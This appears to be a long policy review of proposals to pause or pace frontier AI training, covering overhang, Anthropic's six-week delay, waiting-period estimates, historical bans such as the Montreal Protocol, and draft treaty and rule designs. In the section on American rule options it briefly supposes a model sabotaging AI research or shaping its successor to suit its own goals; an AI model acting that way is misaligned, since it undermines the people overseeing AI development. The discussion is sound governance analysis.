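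The two AI halts so far ended within a month, which also supports Grace. But both took away a product that people were already using. A training pause would withhold models that nobody had tried, so the public might miss them as little as Indian farmers missed an aubergine they had never grown. AI developers and their investors, though, know what they would be losing, and they have far more influence than the aubergine's few supporters did.

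Barnett's worry is most convincing for proposals that end only when people agree. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which sets scientific agreement and public support as its two conditions, is very close to Ramesh's moratorium, and neither specifies who decides when enough people are satisfied.

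## How much delay a pause buys, and what happens when it ends

Most people who propose a pause intend it to end. A pause can delay dangerous capabilities by much more or much less time than it lasts. The delay is the time between when a given capability would have arrived without the pause and when it arrives with the pause. If a six-month pause stops all progress and developers then continue at their old speed, the delay is six months. If they catch up afterwards, the delay shrinks, possibly to nothing. If investors and researchers leave the field during the pause, the delay can exceed six months.

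### The overhang argument

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that halting AI progress and later resuming it in a worse position seems like a blunder. One reason to expect a worse position is an overhang of unused resources. The argument has four premises:

1. Chips and ideas keep accumulating during the halt.
2. The limit then lifts all at once.
3. Developers use the accumulated stock immediately.
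4. The jump that follows is more dangerous than steady growth would have been.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger disputes the claim that chips would keep improving at the same pace during a pause. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, so stopping it would take away much of the money that pays for better ones. A ban would also deter investors, who can move their money quickly. Researchers and students would leave more slowly but be harder to win back. This objection is strong against the ban Heninger was considering, which would stop all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years. It is weaker against a training pause of a few months, because customers would still need chips to run existing models and few people change careers that fast.

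Governments also seldom lift a restriction completely. After Asilomar, biologists resumed their work under rules that had not existed before the moratorium. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the jump may never come if the limit lasts or if officials lift it gradually. A pause with a fixed end date is the most likely to end all at once, since every company knows that its rivals will restart on the same day.

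Developers can't use all of the stock immediately, because a large training run takes months even when the chips are available. Engineers who have never managed a run of that size will probably encounter new faults. These delays spread the jump out but don't prevent it. Better algorithms are quicker to use, and Larsen and colleagues worry that unused ones could leak or be stolen, which would help developers who had never paused.

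The usual argument that a jump is more dangerous is that it would give safety researchers less time with the newest models and society less time to get used to them. Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained earlier. Suppose that without a halt, researchers would have 12 months to study models just short of the dangerous level. A one-year halt now would give them 12 more months with current models, but the catch-up afterwards would cut their time with the near-dangerous models to six months. The halt is still worthwhile unless a month near the end is worth more than two months now. Amodei made this kind of objection to the 2023 pause, arguing that it came too early.

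### The jump after a one-year cap

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Suppose governments cap training runs at the size of today's largest for one year. If chip production continues, developers can start runs five times as large on the day the cap ends, the same size they would have started that day without a cap.

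If chip production stops too, the jump depends on where the fivefold growth comes from. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter multiplies by 2.5 every year, and the world's stock of chips grows at roughly the same rate. Training runs also get about 1.4 times longer each year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 (5 ÷ (2.5 × 1.4)) must come from leading developers acquiring a larger share of the world's chips or using more of their own in a single run. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

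| Source of growth over the year | Chip production continues | Chip production stops |
|---|---|---|
| More and better chips in the world | 2.5 times | none |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Larger share of chips in the biggest run | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Possible jump in the largest run | about 5 times | about 2 times |

The split is rough, because the growth rates come from different periods. The twofold jump may also be an overestimate, since Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their maximum useful length around 2027. Without longer runs, the jump would be only 1.4-fold.

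A fivefold increase in compute equals less than a year of progress in capabilities, because algorithms improve too. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year under the cap, compute and algorithms together would grow 5 × 6 = 30 times in a year without the cap and 6 times with it. On a logarithmic scale, the missing factor of five is ln 5 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 47% of a year's growth, so developers would be nearly six months behind when the cap ended, rather than twelve.

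Once the cap ended, developers would recover most of what they had lost. A run started the next day would be as large as it would have been without the cap and would finish at the same time. The cap would delay capabilities that were due while it lasted or shortly afterwards, but those due a few years later would arrive almost on schedule. If chip production had stopped, developers could recover only a factor of two. The remaining factor of 2.5 would keep them about three months behind unless chip production later grew faster than before.

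Other kinds of limit leave companies with other resources to use when the limit ends. A company that had to move chips from research to customers can move them back, and one that had to wait before using a new model will have a finished model ready. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers a wait that blocks only the use of a new model, because also blocking the training of the next one would let better algorithms pile up unused.

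### Heninger's search for precedents

If overhangs were common, we should see them in other technologies. Heninger looked through a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for cost and production over time, and 21 case studies of how technologies had improved. He searched the resulting several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

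The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war shifted industry to other work, and did not really resume until a jet-powered car set the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not get them easily until after 1958. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years after the 1963 record, but did not quite return to the earlier trend before another pause began. Heninger adds that few people put much money into the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car earlier, and the jump would have been smaller.

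Optical fibre better fits the expected pattern of a pause followed by a full return to the trend, but its pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed three changes to work at once before they could build the next generation of cables. Prohibition is the obvious case of a fully reversed ban, but Heninger could not find alcohol production costs from before and after it. People drank less after repeal than before the ban, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

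He concludes that overhang is possible, but that AI progress would more likely resume at the same speed or more slowly. The search is good evidence that industries don't automatically return to their old trend, but weaker evidence about a short cap on training compute, because hardly any of these technologies had been through a temporary ban that ended completely. A carmaker also had to invent a new kind of car to use a jet engine, while an AI developer can use extra chips in a familiar kind of training run. The fivefold figure is best read as an upper limit on what a one-year cap could release.

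### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

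Most other work continued. Customers kept access to current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and the delay did not cover all of the company's research and development (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*). However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders from the teams that build models. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

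A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a real pause or just the normal gap between two training runs, which Anthropic would have spent on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't check, because they don't know the original schedule. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, since the company is giving up work on its next products.

### What the models predict

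The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the six-week delay using its model of how AI development might speed up as AI does more of the research. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other new measure postponed them longer in the model. Under this measure, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

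Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model for a later milestone, superintelligence:

| Wait before each new model is used for AI research | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
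| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait only) |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's results don't confirm them independently, because both come from the same model.

So a 42-day delay gains two or three days, while a repeated 14-day wait gains 14 or more. Anthropic's delay happens once and holds up one model, while researchers keep working with the models they have. If the next model would make their work 10% faster, getting it six weeks late would set them back by 10% of six weeks, or about four days. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that existing pre-trained models are good enough for further post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the postponed run would matter even less.

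A waiting period applies to every new model, so researchers are always working with a slightly older one. Suppose help from AI doubles the speed of research every six months. A 14-day wait then makes research about 5% slower, and a year's work takes about 20 days longer. A 60-day wait makes it about 20% slower, and the same work takes about 94 days longer. More of the work happens under the rule when the milestone is later, which helps explain why the delays grow from left to right in the table. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but the waits have a limited effect in it for a similar reason. As Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

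### The assumptions behind the estimates

Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements and use each one immediately. The estimates for the 14-day wait also depend on it staying in place until the milestone, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. A delay at Anthropic alone would not postpone the milestone if a rival reached it first.

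The results also depend on how much AI already speeds up research. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026) argues that the true share is below half, because the company would also have given its researchers more computing power to keep up with their ideas. If Tadepalli is right, withholding a new model from researchers would slow them less than METR's estimate implies, and limiting their computing power would slow them more.

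That second effect could be large. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, and proposes a cap of 15%. With labour unchanged, the formula gives (15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52, so progress would slow by about half. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving their successors faster and faster) by a year. The formula makes that plausible, since a year's work would take about two years at half speed. But the 64% is an illustration, and the exponent is uncertain.

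None of the waiting periods in the table comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped for 14 days after each generation, the pauses would add only 84 days in total.

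### What safety work can gain without much delay

Starting a training run late can still be useful if it lets a company finish other work first. If Anthropic finishes its security work before the run instead of halfway through it, the model is safer from thieves even if it arrives only three days later than planned, because better security can't recover weights that have already been stolen. Alignment work can also benefit from being done first when it changes how the company trains the model.

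The staff transfers could matter more than the six weeks. A hundred people contribute about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, but 100 if they stay for a year. The transfers would continue to help after pretraining began, and they also take experienced people away from making models more capable.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The extra safety research still reduces the chance of catastrophe at full speed, from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan also tested rules that slowed capability research, and the best of them reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

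Those percentages depend on the unverified assumption that more compute reliably produces knowledge that makes AI safer. Lifland, who expects alignment to take many years even with AI's help, would probably disagree with that assumption. If he is right, moving chips and people for a few months cannot replace a long delay.

Extra time also helps only if companies use it. After some temporary slowdowns in early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January. It has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, but the company itself will decide whether to start the run.

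## Do the historical lessons carry over to AI?

Opponents of a sudden AI pause often appeal to history. Written out in full, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Abrupt bans usually fail, because people carry on in another way or place, or because the government gives up.
2. A sudden halt to AI training would resemble those bans in the ways that matter.
3. A failed pause would leave the world worse off than no pause at all.
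4. So governments should avoid a sudden pause.

Applying the lessons of past bans to AI is an argument from analogy, which infers that two things alike in some ways will be alike in another. The similarities have to include whatever caused the outcome. Prohibition and an AI pause might both start with a vote in Congress, but how many people would evade them depends on how eager customers are and how easy the banned activity is to hide.

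The argument is also incomplete, because even if bans usually fail, a sudden pause might succeed, and the benefit could be large enough to justify the risk of failure.

### Which bans people remember

The historical record may overstate how often bans fail, because failed bans leave ruined harvests, smugglers' trials and data for economists, while a ban that works may leave almost nothing to study. Suppose 30 of 100 abrupt bans fail, and historians write about 90% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Readers will find 27 failures and 14 successes, and will conclude that about two-thirds of bans fail.

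Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists technologies that people wanted but never built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks people misread such cases afterwards by assuming that the technology would never have worked. He accepts that technologies were sometimes abandoned because they wouldn't have worked, or at least because the people in charge believed they wouldn't.

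Maas's list is good evidence that restraint is more common than it looks. It is weaker evidence about abrupt bans, because in most of these cases a government cancelled its own project and didn't need anyone else to obey. Maas was also looking for examples of restraint, so his list has the opposite bias from the usual one. A fairer method is to count every case in a field, and criminologists have come close to doing that.

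### Counting displacement in crime prevention

When police protect one street, burglars may move to the next, an effect called displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found some displacement in 26% of the 572 tests for it, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. Offenders moved to another place in 23% of the tests for that kind of displacement, to another type of crime in 26%, and to another kind of target in 33%.

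In 27% of the tests, crime fell even in places the project didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. It happens partly because offenders don't know how far the new measures reach. Similarly, AI developers who were unsure exactly what a pause prohibited might also avoid work that it allowed.

The 26% is how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved, so it is not a leakage rate. To estimate how much moved, Guerette and Bowers used 13 studies in which they could add up the gains and losses. When crime moved to another area, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the projects still tended to reduce crime overall.

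Some displacement must have escaped these tests. Nearly half of them looked only for crime that moved to another place, so they would have missed a burglar who took up internet fraud. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a later review that combined 40 tests, warns that displacement is very hard to detect because it can take many forms.

A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that many of these offenders were not very determined. A casual shoplifter won't cross town just because the local supermarket has hired a guard. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is more likely among career criminals, people who do it for money, and people who already know of other targets. AI companies fit that description much better than the shoplifter, because they have billions of dollars at stake and employ specialists who know many other ways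 to improve a model. One in four is therefore probably too low for them.

The claim that abrupt bans usually fail is too broad. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban collapsed, but the sudden halts to recombinant DNA and bird flu experiments held. The cases better support the narrower claim that abrupt bans tend to fail when many people want what is banned and can still get it or a substitute.

### The Montreal Protocol

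The most successful ban on a profitable product was gradual. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every country has ratified, controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that nearly 99% of the banned chemicals have been phased out. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

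A CFC molecule does the same damage wherever it escapes, so the Montreal Protocol would have achieved little if factories had moved to countries outside it. Several of its rules discouraged such moves. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits this rule with removing outsiders' competitive advantage. The treaty also gave poorer countries more time to comply and a fund to help them pay for the change. The OECD counts this fund among the treaty's main innovations, along with its procedure for tightening the limits step by step.

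That procedure let countries agree before they were ready for a complete ban. The first version only required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 and 1992, as evidence of damage grew and companies developed replacements, countries strengthened this to a full phase-out by 1996, with developing countries following by 2010. Permanent expert panels advised governments on the science and the available replacements, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes.

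Even so, the treaty had most of the problems other bans have had. Smugglers sold CFCs in rich countries in the 1990s. The first replacements also damaged ozone, though less, and in July 2026, nearly four decades after signing the treaty, members had still not finished phasing them out. The next replacements were greenhouse gases. The 2016 agreement to phase those down should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

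An exemption has also grown into a serious loophole. The treaty allows factories to use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products, because its drafters expected this use to decline and only about 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. A study described by Down To Earth found that this use rose 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At that rate, the ozone layer will recover about seven years late. A training pause would also have exemptions, and its drafters could misjudge their growth just as badly.

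### How scientists caught the illegal CFC-11

The worst known violation involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Production should have ended everywhere by 2010, and the amount in the air was falling, but after 2012 it began to fall more slowly than it should have. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US government's atmospheric research agency announced that somebody must be making CFC-11 again. Emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes a year, to 25% above their 2002–2012 average, according to CIRES's *Emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas are back on the decline* (2021). A second investigation traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China.

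China announced more inspections and tougher enforcement. Inspectors found far less illegal production than the air samples implied, yet emissions dropped anyway. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that they fell by 26% in one year, from about 70,000 tonnes to 52,000. Two independent measuring networks detected the decline, which started before the pandemic. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of it, with a wide margin of error, so producers elsewhere had probably been cheating as well. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting fall in emissions of another banned gas.

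Some of the damage is irreversible. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is probably still inside building foam and will leak out for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal production increased the amount of CFC-11 stored in foam by 6% to 45%.

The Protocol shows that displacement doesn't have to defeat a worldwide ban on something profitable. But it isn't evidence that a sudden ban would work, because companies had years to prepare. It also had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Refrigerators worked about as well without CFCs, so customers lost little, whereas nobody has a safe replacement for a more capable AI model. And a measuring station in Hawaii could detect CFCs that factories didn't report, but training a model releases nothing so distinctive. Even with the station's data, scientists took about five years to expose the cheating. The ozone layer could survive that delay,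 but in five years AI went from a chatbot that struggled with school algebra to systems that prove famous conjectures.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The objections in them are that AI is software, that it changes much faster, that private companies lead it, and that nothing has united governments the way the bombing of Hiroshima did. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The same goes for the bans on alcohol, opium and Bitcoin mining, if we compare them with AI feature by feature.

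| Feature | Frontier AI training | An earlier case for comparison | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A handful of companies | CFC makers; genetics laboratories in 1974 | Helps |
| Key input | Advanced chips, from very few factories | Ephedrine, also from a handful of factories | Helps if the rules have no gaps |
| Visibility | Large sites are obvious, but their computations are not | Poppy fields, which satellites can see and identify | Helps partly |
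| Demand | Very strong | Methamphetamine | Hinders |
| State interest | Strong in the United States and China | Soviet biological weapons | Hinders |
| Speed of change | Compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year | None of the cases comes close | Hinders more each year |

Frontier AI has few producers, which is its clearest difference from the products whose bans failed. American police had to watch thousands of bars and Brazilian officials thousands of farms, but in a month an inspector could visit every company now training frontier models. The chip supply is just as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

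Concentrated supply is not enough to make controls work, since methamphetamine producers repeatedly found gaps in the ephedrine controls. Many of the works Hatz reviewed nevertheless propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium, because chips are physical objects and algorithms are not. The comparison is imperfect because uranium emits detectable radiation and has only one major use apart from weapons, while AI chips have thousands of lawful uses. Anyone who stole a copy of a finished model could also use it without having to train it.

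AI training is also only partly visible. A satellite can identify a poppy field by its appearance. It can also find a data centre that draws a gigawatt, but it can't tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training the next model. To find out, inspectors would need access to the site or some way of reading what the chips had been doing. One of the works in Hatz's review, a study of nuclear inspections, concludes that governments could make the problem no harder than ones they have handled before if they concentrated on the chips and started developing the methods early. A government that pauses training by surprise will not have done this preparation.

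Demand for better models is very strong, but unlike addicts who can't get methamphetamine, programmers who can't get next year's model can still use this year's. Users should therefore be less desperate to evade a pause than most people who have lived under bans, though the same isn't true of the companies and investors who have bet on better models.

According to Maas, governments found it easier to abandon technologies in the past when the projects took a long time and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. But AI earns money at every stage, and several companies develop it. Public dislike of AI has grown since Maas wrote in 2022, judging by American votes against data centres, but those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and water.

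State interest may be the most serious obstacle. No army needed CFCs, but states did want nuclear weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Hatz cites work arguing that a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. China's dismissal of pacing as a "Cold War tactic" suggests that they haven't yet agreed.

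Rapid progress would gradually erode the advantages at the top of the table. Suppose that matching today's best model takes a $500 million training run. If the compute required keeps falling sixfold a year, the same ability will cost about $14 million after two years, which thousands of companies could afford. At half that speed, it would cost about $83 million. A pause would therefore start out like the ban on CFCs, with a few conspicuous producers, and become more like the ban on methamphetamine the longer it lasted. The comparison with failed bans is weak for a halt of several months and much stronger for one of several years, unless governments keep tightening the rules. State interest, however, would be a problem from the first day.

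### Would a failed pause be worse than none?

In September 2023, Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, made the best-known case that a pause would backfire. She argued that the pause governments would probably adopt, unlike the one supporters imagine, would leave out some countries, restrict software but not chips, and end abruptly. She expected such a pause to increase the risk of catastrophe in three ways.

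A pause, she argued, would hold back safety research, because researchers learn by trying ideas on capable models and correcting what goes wrong. Before the first powerful language models appeared in 2020, in her view, the field had nothing realistic to experiment on and produced mostly theories that turned out to be irrelevant. Hardware would also improve during a pause, so AI would leap forward when the pause ended, leaving little time to notice and fix mistakes. A pause would also drive research underground and to countries with looser rules. The least cautious researchers would be the most willing to follow, perhaps by working remotely.

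She added that the countries outside the pause would in effect set its deadline. As they caught up, pressure to resume would grow, and a government that felt threatened might even attack a foreign data centre. Some supporters of a moratorium had already said they would accept that risk.

Her point about safety research, like Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause, was strongest when GPT-4 was the best model available. Researchers now have plenty to study without training anything larger. The years before 2020 are also a poor guide to a training pause, because researchers had no capable models then, whereas during a pause they would still have today's. Her objection would become stronger again in a long pause, once researchers had learned most of what they could from those models. The jump after a pause is also a real concern, but after a one-year cap it would mostly make up for the progress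 delayed by the cap.

The risk of a pause pushing work to careless developers depends on how much work moves and how careless they are. If 40% of the risky work moves elsewhere and the rest stops, total risk rises only if the work that moves becomes more than two and a half times as dangerous. This calculation assumes that total risk is the sum of the risks from each project. If most of the danger comes from whoever builds a superintelligent system first, the number of projects matters less than which developer wins. A pause that changed the winner from a careful company to a reckless one could do great harm even if little work moved.

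Like Barnett, Belrose feared that a worldwide pause would need a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny. Jeffrey Heninger disagrees. He points out that the United States completed almost no newly planned nuclear power stations in the 45 years after 1978, because regulators made new reactors steadily less profitable. The rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have guessed that a war or a police state was coming. Heninger expects that a halt to AI could be as undramatic as the nuclear slowdown.

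Heninger's explanation is that inventing a technology is harder than copying it. Most new ideas in an industry come from a few cities with the right mix of money, skills and laws, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it seldom reappears in another country. Bitcoin mining's move out of China is consistent with this explanation, because the miners were running machines that already existed.

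Nuclear power is a reassuring comparison partly because countries could use coal and gas instead. Its decline was also gradual, so it is weak evidence about a sudden halt. More importantly, China already has its own AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, so a second cluster wouldn't have to start from nothing. Heninger acknowledges that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that a finished system is easy to send abroad. His examples mostly cover about 50 years, and he doesn't claim that we can learn much from them about a thousand-year halt.

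Some people would still reject a long halt because they think the world needs AI to survive. Heninger quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who estimated a more than 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI, and about a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. If those estimates are right, giving up AI would be a mistake. Heninger agrees that pandemics, stagnation and dictatorship are serious dangers, but he thinks each is far less than 50% likely and that people can work on all of them without advanced AI.

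### Which numbers decide the matter

Supporters of a fast halt reply that it makes sense even if it does harm and some developers evade it, because human extinction would be permanent. They argue that the damage from a mistaken halt can be repaired, since a delayed medicine still arrives and a lost investment can be made good.

A small model shows how far this reasoning goes. Let f be the chance that the pause fails. If it works, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by g percentage points, and if it fails, it raises that chance by b points. Let c stand for its ordinary costs, such as lost income and later medicines, measured as the number of points of catastrophe risk that would be equally bad. The pause is worth trying if:

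(1 − f) × g > f × b + c

Rearranging gives (g − c) ÷ (g + b) as the highest chance of failure at which a pause still makes sense. In the table, c is 0.2 points.

| Benefit if the pause works (g) | A failure does no extra harm (b = 0) | A failure adds 1 point (b = 1) | A failure adds 4 points (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 95% | 76% | 48% |
| 1 point | 80% | 40% | 16% |

If a failed pause only wastes money, even one that fails nine times in ten can be worth trying for a benefit of 4 points. If failure adds as much risk as success removes, the pause must succeed more often than it fails. The historical claim that abrupt bans usually fail therefore cannot settle whether a pause is worth trying, because it concerns only the chance of failure. The answer depends at least as much on how the risk removed by success compares with the risk added by failure, and past bans provide little evidence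 about either.

The ordinary costs usually matter less. Doubling c to 0.4 lowers the 76% only to 72%. These costs become decisive for people who think a catastrophe would be only a few times worse than the pause itself. Someone who thinks extinction would destroy an enormously valuable future can treat c as practically zero, and in that sense irreversible harm justifies a costly halt. But it doesn't make b any smaller. The failures Belrose describes, a sudden jump in capabilities or a reckless developer in the lead, could end in the same irreversible catastrophe, so caution alone doesn't settle whether to pause.

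A pause can still succeed if some of the activity it stops moves elsewhere. If this displacement removes 40% of a 4-point benefit, 2.4 points remain, and with b at 1 the pause is still worth trying as long as the chance of failure is no higher than 65%.

Both g and b depend heavily on who pauses. If the United States paused alone, Chinese developers would keep working, so g would be small, and the loss of the American lead might make b large for anyone who trusts American developers more. If both countries paused, g would be larger and the fear of falling behind would mostly disappear. A joint pause could therefore be a better choice than an American one even if it were more likely to fail.

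## Designing a training or compute pause

Anyone drafting an AI pause has to decide what triggers it, which work it covers, how much notice developers get and who is exempt. They must also decide how far it applies abroad, how inspectors check compliance, whether anyone is compensated, what conditions end it and in what order the limits are lifted. A draft treaty, a list of possible rules for American companies and an outline of a federal law answer many of these questions.

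### A treaty that could last decades

The strictest plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide coalition with these limits:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
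- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, so developers can't simply keep improving a finished frontier model. People could keep using existing models, but the limits on new ones are so low that DeepSeek could not legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

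Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after two years the same chips could match today's 10²⁴ run in under seven months. With a sixfold yearly gain, they would need about seven weeks.

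The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms too. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits on chips meaningful. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would suggest forbidden research.

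The plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, might expose companies' secrets to inspectors, and would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is close. For everyone else, the draft includes a staged start, with transparency first and the full limits later.

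### Four options for American companies

The AI Futures Project published its options in August 2026, a week after the employees' letter asking for tools to slow down.

The simplest pause would temporarily stop companies from improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

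Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. For a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would fall to about a third of its current speed, since (5 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.32. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, auditors would check only that the company publishes the code and results. A company gains little from disguising capabilities research as safety research if its rivals can read it. Gan's economic model suggests that fixing such a share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety research also makes models more capable.

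An age limit would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Researchers would then always work with older and better-understood models. The rule would also delay a model's first chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals.

The last option is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors. That ceiling permits about an 11% chance over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). The group thinks a risk ceiling would be the best rule if officials ran it well, because companies could speed up whenever they had good evidence of safety. But nobody can measure such a risk objectively, so the rule gives an incompetent or malicious government a lot of discretion.

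The group first recommended choosing either the compute shares or the age limit. In November, elifland and romeo leaned towards combining a compute cap with a limit on the models used for research (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026). The cap slows research immediately, while the limit matters more in the long run.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposes a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators embedded in the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and pace frontier development.

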